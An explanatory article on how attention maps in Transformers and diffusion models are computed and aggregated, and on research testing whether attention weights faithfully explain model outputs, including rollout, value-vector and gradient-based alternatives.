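# What Attention Maps Reveal and Conceal in Transformers and Diffusion Models

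## What is an attention map?

An attention map is a picture of numbers from inside a neural network. The network is usually a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models and most leading image generators. Its central calculation, attention, uses numbers between 0 and 1, called attention weights, to set how much each piece of the input contributes to the processing of every other piece. The map shows these weights as a grid of shaded squares over words or as a heat map over an image.

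Attention weights are easier to interpret than most quantities inside such a network, because each one corresponds to a pair of recognisable things, such as two words or a word and a patch of a picture. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes how attention maps became a standard way of explaining Transformers, on the assumption that a large weight marks an important input, and how later experiments challenged that assumption.

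### The attention calculation

A Transformer works on tokens, which are units such as word pieces or image patches, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. It has a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. Attention is the part of a layer that passes information between tokens. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first Transformer, a translation model with six layers in each of its two halves and eight heads in each attention step. A model therefore has a separate attention map for every head in every layer, and all of these maps change with the input.

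Each head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For every token, the head multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query and key are used only to set the weights, while the value is the content that the token passes on. The matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row.

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The more closely a query and a key point in the same direction, the larger their dot product. Each dot product is then divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. If those entries behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so vectors with many entries produce large scores. When scores are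 large, the softmax output barely responds to small changes in them, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled attention trained badly.

The softmax turns each row of scores into shares. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row. Take a head with d = 64, as in the 2017 model, so that √d = 8, and a token whose query has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the keys of three tokens:

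| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of query and key | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Score, after division by 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| e to the power of the score | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Weight (share of the total, 11.11) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Without the division, token 1 would have received 0.9997 of the weight. The last step multiplies the value vectors by the weights and adds them, so the head's output for this token is 0.67 times the first vector, plus 0.24 times the second, plus 0.09 times the third. An attention map shows the bottom row of the table as three shaded squares and leaves out the value vectors.

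Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would have given the same row, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A weight of 0.67 therefore means that token 1 matched better than the other tokens, but not necessarily that it matched well. The weights must also add up to 1 even when no token is a good match, and in practice a good deal of attention goes to tokens with little meaning of their own, called attention sinks.

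### From words to images

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, so a sentence of ten tokens gives a ten-by-ten grid. In a language model that writes from left to right, no token may attend to a later one. The model sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights 0 and leaves nearly half of the grid blank.

Cross-attention links two sequences by taking the queries from one and the keys and values from the other. In the 2017 translation model, the queries came from the translation in progress and the keys and values from the source sentence. Image generators use the same arrangement to connect a picture to its prompt.

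A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and produces an image by removing noise in repeated passes, called denoising steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version that matters most for attention maps, which became the basis of the Stable Diffusion models. To save computation, the network denoises a latent, a compressed grid that represents the image. With eightfold compression, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. After the last denoising step, a decoder expands the latent into pixels.

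The prompt enters at the cross-attention layers of the denoising network. Each position in the noisy latent supplies a query, and each prompt token supplies a key and a value. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that each position receives a weighted mix of vectors derived from the text. The weights at each position sum to 1 across the prompt tokens.

Many newer generators have no separate cross-attention. They use joint attention, a single attention calculation over one sequence of text and image tokens. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024), makes its image tokens by cutting the latent into patches of two by two positions and treating each patch as a token. According to *TIDE* (2026), most state-of-the-art models now use joint attention.

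*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li et al., 2026) divides the joint grid into four blocks: text attending to text, text to image, image to text, and image to image. The image-to-text block looks like the old cross-attention map, but its rows no longer add up to 1 because each image token also attends to other image tokens. When the image model Qwen-Image drew "An apple", only about a quarter of the image tokens' attention went to text, averaged over layers, heads and steps, so a heat map for one word shows part of that quarter.

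Joint attention also changes the text vectors. Every layer revises the text tokens along with the image tokens, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out, whereas with cross-attention the denoising network takes the text encoder's output as fixed. By a late layer, the column labelled "apple" belongs to a vector that may have absorbed a good deal of information from the image. The label names a position in the prompt, and even with cross-attention the vector at that position never represented the word alone, because the text encoder had already mixed in information from other words.

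### How to make a heat map

*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, DAAM. For a word in the prompt, such as "monkey" in "monkey with hat walking", DAAM takes the weight that each image position gives to that word and arranges these weights in a grid by position. The denoising network works at several resolutions, so the grids differ in size. DAAM enlarges each one to the size of the image with bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between coarse cells, then adds the grids together over all heads, layers and denoising steps. The result is a soft heat map. Keeping only the pixels that reach some fraction of the map's maximum, such as 40%, gives a hard outline.

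A heat map is easy to misread because it shows one word's weights across all image positions, while the softmax makes the weights at each position add up to 1 across the words. A bright region in the map for "monkey" means that "monkey" has a larger share of the weight there than at other positions. Another word may have an even larger share in the same region, but only that word's map would show it.

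The averaging also discards a lot of information. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a run of 30 denoising steps yields 3,840 grids for each token, which the recipe reduces to one. Other researchers reduce them differently. *CoCoNO* (2024) uses only the 16 by 16 grids, drops the start-of-text token, rescales the weights of the remaining tokens, and averages over layers and heads. On an image 512 pixels wide, each cell of such a grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so fine detail in the enlarged map comes from interpolation. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the steps separate to show how a word's map changes as the image forms.

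Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how much two of these choices, the heads and the cut-off, matter in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*. They generated 100 pictures of ten kinds of animal and compared the heat map for the animal's name with an outline from a separate segmentation model. They scored each match by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. With all 128 heads and a cut-off of 40% of the maximum, the average score was 0.75. Raising the cut-off to 50% lowered it to 0.63. At the 40% cut-off, using only the 30 heads most associated with animals gave 0.78, and using only the 30 least associated gave 0.62. The test covers one old model and one easy kind of prompt, but the pictures and attention weights were the same throughout, so the differences in score came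 from how the maps were made.

Papers seldom discuss some routine choices in making an attention map. A long word may occupy several tokens, so researchers must choose whether to add or average the tokens' weights. They must also choose a colour scale. If it runs from each map's minimum to its maximum, a word with very little attention anywhere looks as vivid as a word with a lot.

### Alignment plots

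Researchers were reading attention weights as explanations before the Transformer existed. Early neural translation systems compressed each source sentence into one vector of fixed length, which hurt their translations of long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept a vector for every source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. They printed the weights as greyscale grids, with the English words along one side and the French along the other. In one grid, a bright diagonal breaks at "European Economic Area", where French reverses the order of the three words, so "zone" lines up with "Area". They wrote that such a plot shows which source positions "were considered more important" for each output word.

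Vaswani and colleagues carried that reading over to the Transformer. They listed interpretability as a "side benefit" and ended their paper with attention plots for selected sentences. In one, several heads in the fifth layer connect "making" with the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads concentrate their weight on a few words when processing "its", apparently resolving what the pronoun refers to.

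*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), published in the same month, systematically compared attention weights in pre-Transformer systems of the Bahdanau type with word alignments from an established statistical tool. For five translation directions, the source word with the highest weight was the aligned word between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time. For German into English, the figure was 14.9%. The weights were one position away from the expected word, yet the translations were good. The paper does not explain the shift, but it notes that the network's vector for each word already contains information from the whole sentence, so a neighbouring position could plausibly have supplied what the translation needed.

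### Three questions to ask of a map

The German–English grid accurately records the attention weights, but it is a poor guide to which word the system was translating. Whether the grid counts as a failure depends on what the reader wanted to learn from it: where the system drew information from, what information it moved, or whether that information changed the output.

Attention weights directly indicate where a head gets its information. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small Transformers, treats a head as moving information from one token's vector to another's. Queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from. What arrives depends on two other matrices, one that produces the values and one that maps the result into the receiving token's vector. The paper calls these two processes "completely separable",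 which implies that two heads with identical maps can move entirely different content.

An attention map shows which positions a head attends to, but the vector at a position can carry information from earlier in the text as well as the word there. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The map alone doesn't explain this weight. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, so the head was apparently responding to the mismatch between the two countries. The researchers' viewing tool therefore shows the weights together with an analysis of what produced them and what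 the head passed on.

The information a head moves may not change the output, because later layers may not use it or another head may deliver the same information. Finding out requires an intervention in which one part is changed, the rest is held fixed, and the output is observed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat heat maps as claims about which parts of an input mattered more, and describe how to test them. If a map is accurate, erasing the words it ranks highest should change the model's decision, and erasing the lowest-ranked words should not. They add that a heat map can only be accurate on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently. Language often violates this assumption. In "not good", for example, the effect of "good" depends on "not", which separate brightness values for the two words cannot express.

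Jacovi and Goldberg also set the vocabulary that most of the later debate uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its result, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model worked. Neither a panel's approval nor better performance by users is therefore evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge might accept a risk score's explanation without question.

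They also argue for asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or input, rather than labelling it simply "faithful" or "unfaithful", because any explanation that condenses a computation loses some of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

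An explanation needs legibility as well as faithfulness. Legibility is the degree to which a person can read from a display what a model did and why. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) remark in *Is Attention Explanation?* that if transparency to the user did not matter, "the most faithful explanation is the black-box model itself". The two qualities can conflict. The 3,840 grids behind a single heat map preserve far more of the computation than their average does, but hardly anyone could read them.

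## Do attention weights show which words a language model relied on?

Attention weights roughly indicate which words influenced a language model, but they don't reliably explain individual outputs. Researchers began testing this seriously in 2019, when two papers found evidence against treating the weights as explanations. A third paper replied that the first paper's conclusion was too strong.

### Attention and other measures of importance

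Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted sum of the hidden states, and an output layer turned the sum into a prediction. They trained these models to judge film reviews, sort news articles, spot drug side effects in tweets, identify diabetes and types of anaemia in hospital discharge summaries, answer questions about short texts, and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

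They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They compared attention's ranking of the words with the rankings from two established measures. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn and records how much the prediction changes. A gradient gives the rate at which the prediction changes for a very small change in the word's input. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 for some newsgroup posts to 0.47 for some hospital records. Between attention and leave-one-out, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. The gradient figure for film reviews was 0.37, which means that the two rankings put just over two-thirds of word pairs in the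 same order, compared with half by chance.

Weak agreement between two imperfect measures does not show which one is wrong, and Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. They also conceded that irrelevant words, which are ranked almost arbitrarily, could have lowered τ. Bibal and colleagues describe a later comparison in which Neely and colleagues found that several established methods agreed only slightly with one another, and rejected agreement as a test.

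Two further results nevertheless suggest that attention is the problem in these models. Leave-one-out agreed better with gradients than with attention on all but one dataset. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This is probably because an LSTM's vector for a word may hold information from the whole text, as already seen in translation systems.

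### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended heavily to "waste" and output 0.01, on a scale where 1 is positive. Keeping everything else fixed, they found other weights that favoured "was" and still gave 0.01. They argued that a reader of the second map would attribute the prediction to "was", and that the two words cannot both be responsible.

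They repeated this across the datasets in two ways. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. For them, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record were almost enough to establish the diagnosis.

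The search shows that very different weights can produce the same prediction. It does not show that the actual weights played no part. Suppose a model scores a review by multiplying the evidence in each word by that word's attention weight and adding the results:

| | "superb" | "moving" | "the" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the word | +4 | +4 | 0 | |
| Actual weights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
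| Alternative A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Alternative B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Alternative A gives the same score because "superb" and "moving" carry equal evidence. It shows that the model could have reached its score mainly through "moving". The actual weights still mattered, because 3.2 of the 3.6 points came through "superb", and alternative B would have cut the score to 0.8.

If all three words had carried +4, however, every set of weights would have given a score of 4, and the map would have explained nothing. Finding one alternative set of weights that gives the same score cannot distinguish this case from the one in the table. Shuffling the weights is better evidence because it samples the alternatives instead of searching for the most favourable one. In a long review, most shuffles should move the large weights onto words like "the". Yet in the review with "waste", the median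 shuffle changed the output by only 0.006, which suggests that most of the hidden states carried much the same evidence. In research that Bibal and colleagues summarise, Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states more distinct, and the attention weights became more faithful, which supports this explanation.

### Erasing the weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently ran an easier test of attention, asking only whether a weight reflects the importance of the hidden state it multiplies, whichever words that state draws on. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the rest so that they again summed to 1, and reran the final classification step. Their models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted a review's rating. In the last attention layer, some models attended to words and others to whole sentences.

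Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. But even when one weight exceeded the other by 0.4, erasing either often had nearly the same effect. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, neither erasure changed the decision in 84% to 90% of test documents, although these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

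Serrano and Smith therefore also erased weights cumulatively, from largest to smallest, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few erasures. Ranking by attention weight often took fewer erasures than a random order, but usually more than ranking by gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision was to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking was faster in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking was. In some models, the decision didn't change until nearly all the weights had been erased. When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, so that each vector represented a single word, decisions changed after far fewer erasures, and attention did about as well as gradients or better.

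This is stronger evidence than the search for alternatives because it concerns the weights the model actually assigned. The gradient has a built-in advantage, since it measures sensitivity to a weight, which is close to what erasure measures. But the comparison only needs to show that a better ranking exists.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing. Their reply concerned the alternative weights.

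They argued that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one. The example of "superb" and "moving" supports them, because a second possible route to a prediction does not rule out the first, though it does not confirm it either. In a rejoinder published at the time, Jain accepted that a prediction can have several valid causes and asked whether attention shows which one the model used. Jain and Wiegreffe recalled this rejoinder in a joint talk in 2023.

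Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had treated attention weights as independent of the rest of the model. A model computes these weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace inserted new weights for each text separately, and nobody had shown that any trained model would produce them. This is a good reason to doubt that the inserted weights are rival explanations, but a weaker reason to dismiss the experiment, because changing the weights is the usual way to find out whether the output depends on them.

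To meet their own standard, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, one imitator scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.902 for the original, and its weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405. Another imitator reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and still scored 0.905. Such models were harder to find than alternative weights chosen separately for each text, but their existence supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that it should give pause to anyone seeking one true explanation in the weights.

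Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining objection was that Jain and Wallace had no baselines for how much attention weights vary between ordinary models, or for whether the task needs attention at all. Eight models that differed only in their random starting values had similar attention weights on short film-review excerpts. On records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace look less surprising. But this variation also counts against attention maps as explanations, because a map that depends on the random start reflects one training run more than the task.

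For the other baseline, they gave every word the same weight. On two news tasks this barely lowered the score, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so they set those tasks aside: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the remaining four they ran a further test, in which a simpler model processed each word without its context and combined the results with attention weights from different sources. The F1 scores were:

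| Model and source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review excerpts | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
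| Simple model, an imitator's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary and contain some measure of word importance that applies beyond one model. The results support this conclusion but do not show that the LSTM relied on the words it weighted highly. Its weights may also carry information about its prediction, because the network had processed the whole text. The imitator in the last row classified full film reviews as accurately as the original LSTM, scoring 0.905, although its weights were a poor guide for the simple model. Those weights may accurately describe how the imitator works and still miss the words that would help a different model.

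By 2023 little of the dispute was left. Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both sides had been looking for faithful explanations of single predictions, that both had found alternative attention weights, and that whether attention provided a faithful explanation depended on the dataset and the model. They said attention in an LSTM can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions.

### From recurrent networks to Transformers

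People often cite the 2019 results as findings about Transformers. Mondal and Jagtap, for example, describe Jain and Wallace's experiments as a criticism of Transformer maps without mentioning that the networks were recurrent. Each of those networks had one attention layer, directly before the output, that produced one set of weights per prediction. Jain and Wiegreffe calculated that a LLaMA language model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 sets of weights for a text of 100 tokens. The correlations and divergences measured in 2019 cannot be assumed to hold for such a model, but the likely reason for the weak correlations still applies, because a Transformer mixes information between words in every layer.

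The finding that a model can do almost as well with equal weights does not apply in the same way to Transformers, because a Transformer depends on attention to move information between words, while an LSTM has a recurrent encoder to do this. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that altering the learned weights made little difference when a recurrent model classified a single text, but seriously harmed performance in Transformers and in tasks with two texts, such as translation. A Transformer's attention as a whole therefore clearly affects its output, even though researchers can remove some single heads with little harm. It remains doubtful whether a large weight on one word shows that the word was important. Researchers have also trained models, including the Transformer BERT, to display misleading attention.

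### Words that count against the answer

A word may receive a large weight and still push the model away from its answer. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention map uses the same colour for words that support a prediction and words that oppose it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model judged the review negative. "Good service" counted against that judgement, but the attention map does not distinguish it from "horrible garbage".

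Liu and colleagues' test removes the input with the largest weight and measures how the model's confidence in its original answer changes. If that input supported the answer, confidence should fall, so a rise counts as a violation. Removal can itself disrupt a model's predictions, so they averaged the results of three ways of doing it. Raw attention weights produced violations in 31% of cases on customer reviews, 28% on news articles, and 40% for models that answer questions about photographs, where the input was a region of the image. The rate would be 50% if the most heavily weighted input were as likely to oppose the answer as to support it.

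Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the failures to 2%, 3% and 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16%, 18% and 27%, so the gradient's size also helped. When Liu and colleagues varied the depth of text classifiers, violations were more common in those with more layers for almost every method they tried.

A violation means that a reader cannot treat the highlighted words as reasons for the answer. Those words may still be important, since a word can matter by strongly opposing the answer. Standard tests had missed the problem because they remove many inputs at once, which can hide the effect of a single misleading input at the top of the ranking.

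### Tests on language models in 2026

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, applied an erasure test to seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attention scores, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the model's original prediction survived. Because deleting most of a text damages almost any prediction, they repeated this with 50 random sets of equal size as a baseline. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the high-attention tokens did, and chance would give 50%.

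Across the seven models and four tasks, win rates ranged from 44.0% to 94.9%. Basu and Chakraborty call attention faithful when its win rate exceeds 60%, which it did in 16 of the 28 combinations. It did worse than random in four. The Qwen model exceeded 60% on all four tasks. On short film-review sentences, attention beat gradients in every model. Serrano and Smith had found the opposite ranking in recurrent networks, using a different kind of gradient. The gradients often assigned the most importance to function words near the start of the sentence.

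Basu and Chakraborty then replaced the unwanted tokens with words from other texts instead of deleting them. For one Llama model, attention's win rate dropped from 86.4% to 42.6% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but rose from 71.3% to 91.8% on long film reviews. Changing the method switched 5 of the 28 combinations between showing positive evidence and showing none. Both methods can affect the result, since deletion leaves fragments unlike normal text and borrowed words may add evidence of their own. A faithfulness score therefore depends partly on the method of erasure. In the three models they checked, the win rate also had no detectable correlation with how well the highlighted tokens matched those people had marked as important, so a sensible-looking map was no more likely to pass the test.

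Researchers can also change attention weights while a model runs. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax in every head. This increased attention to such tokens, measured five tokens back, by 16% to 24%. If the extra attention helped a model use earlier text, its predictions should have improved, but they did not in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, and in OPT the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The larger LLaMA model seemed to get worse, although that result rests on only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. Because they applied the same increase to every head, the results are evidence against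 using average attention to judge which words matter, but they leave open whether the weights of particular heads show this.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), average attention also didn't show whether a model had obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word. The paper covers cases where the model had a strong tendency to use the word anyway. The mention of the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it didn't, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Here too, a few heads may have behaved differently without changing the average much.

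A method called AT2 tries to find the informative heads. It removes random parts of many inputs, records how the output changes, and learns the combination of heads that best predicts those changes. Once trained, AT2 is faster than leave-one-out because it needs the attention from only one run of the model, while leave-one-out needs a separate run for every passage it removes. *Jevidence* (2026) reports that on four models built on Google's Gemma architecture, AT2's first choice of passage was correct in only 28% to 43% of cases. This was a hard test for AT2, which was designed for written responses, because these models gave probabilities for a set of options. *Jevidence* also notes that some layers in current Qwen models use linear attention, which has no attention weights to display, whichever heads are chosen.

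## What does an attention weight leave out, and can other measures supply it?

An attention weight leaves out most of what a Transformer layer does. It does not show the size of the vector a token passes on, how much of its own vector the receiving token keeps, what the layer does to that vector afterwards, or which other words earlier layers had already mixed in. Other measures can supply much of this, and they usually match a word's measured importance better than raw attention does. But none is consistently best, and different tests sometimes rank the same methods in opposite orders.

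### The value vector

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.09. If a second token has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 3, it contributes a vector of length 0.3. An attention map would show nine times as much attention on the first token, even though its contribution is less than a third as large.

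Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. They used the value vector after the head's output matrix had transformed it, because it reaches the receiving token in that form. They tried the measure on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, using 992 passages from Wikipedia.

The biggest differences from ordinary attention maps were in punctuation and the special tokens that BERT adds to a text. The token that separates two passages often received a very large weight, but its vector tended to be short when its weight was large (rank correlation −0.69), so the two tended to cancel. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so this did not happen. BERT also seems to play down common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75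 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues then used both measures to match words in a German-to-English translation Transformer, taking the highest-scoring German word as the partner of each English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with vector lengths, compared with 28.4% and 21.0% for two established word-alignment tools. Both measures were tested by pairing each row of the map with the English word the model had just written. Pairing the row with the word the model was about to write raised the error rates to 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with lengths, a larger change than switching between the two measures made.

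Measuring a vector's length doesn't account for its direction. If two value vectors of length 3 point in opposite directions and receive equal weights, they cancel out, yet this measure would give both a high score. Later layers may also be sensitive to some directions and not others, so a long vector may not affect the answer.

### Tracing information back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much worse attention weights become as a guide to a word's importance when earlier layers have mixed information between words. They trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not "cabinets". The model predicts the verb's number from the final vector of a classification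 token, an extra token that gathers information from the whole sentence.

One study estimated each word's importance by replacing it with a marker for an unknown word and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the first layer, the classification token's attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these scores. In the other five layers, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.29. In the sentences the study plotted, the weights above the third layer were nearly uniform.

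Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which traces the information at each position back to the input tokens. It accounts for the residual connection, which adds the output of attention to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. A token therefore keeps its own information even if its attention weight on itself is zero.

Rollout averages the attention heads in each layer into one matrix of weights, A, and replaces it with (A + I)/2, where I is the identity matrix. This treats half of each token's new vector as coming from attention and half from its old vector. Multiplying these matrices across all the layers gives each input token's share of each final vector.

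Take two tokens and two layers. Token 1 attends only to itself, while token 2 gives token 1 a weight of 0.8 in layer one and 0.1 in layer two:

| Row for token 2 | From token 1 | From token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer one, attention weights | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer one, with the residual connection | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Layer two, attention weights | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Layer two, with the residual connection | 0.05 | 0.95 |
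| Rollout over both layers | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Token 1's final share is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43. Only 0.05 of this comes from attention to token 1 in layer two. The other 0.38 entered token 2's vector in layer one and stayed there, so a map of layer two alone would not show it.

Attention flow, from the same paper, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow between an input token and a position in a late layer. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the example, token 1 could supply 0.05 directly and 0.4 through token 2, or 0.45 in total. Token 2 could supply 0.6. The two totals add up to more than 1 because each maximum is calculated separately.

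In the sixth layer of the verb model, rollout and flow correlated with the word-replacement scores at 0.71 and 0.70, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. That is a large improvement, but the model was small and trained on a single grammatical task. Abnar and Zuidema also compared each method with gradients in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, using the sentiment of film reviews as the task. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all too low to be of much use.

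Rollout and flow are harder to apply to large language models. Doubling the length of a text requires about four times as much computation for rollout and about sixteen times as much for flow. *AtMan* (2023) rules out flow for large models for this reason. Rollout remains practical, but in a model that writes from left to right, every token can attend to the earliest ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias both methods towards the start of the text. *AtMan* introduces a competing method that suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output. On passages used for question answering, an adapted version of rollout had an average precision of 23.1 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for the new method.

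Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. After each attention step, a feed-forward network transforms every token's vector separately. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) cites research suggesting that language models store factual knowledge in these networks. If one of these networks adds a fact about Paris to the vector at "Paris", the fact did not come from another token, and no combination of attention maps can show where it entered.

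Attention rollout gives equal weight to attention and the residual connection. This is an assumption, since the vector that attention adds may be much longer or shorter than the one already there. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses rollout to describe how the attention matrices combine, not exactly how the tokens' vectors change.

### Evidence for a particular answer

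For a photograph of a cat and a dog, rollout produces the same map whether we are explaining why the model answered "cat" or why it gave some probability to "dog". Gradient-weighted attention, which did well in Liu and colleagues' test, produces a different map for each answer. To explain "dog", it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to that weight. The result is positive if the weight supports "dog" and negative if the weight counts against "dog".

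Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined gradients with relevance, a score that divides responsibility for an output among the numbers that produced it. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a class, such as "dog", and give its output a relevance of 1.
2. Pass the relevance back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each input contributed and keeping the total constant.
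3. At each attention map, multiply the relevance of every weight by its gradient, set negative results to zero, and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix for the residual connection, then multiply the matrices of all the layers, as in rollout.
5. Read the row for the classification token, which gives a score for each patch of the image.

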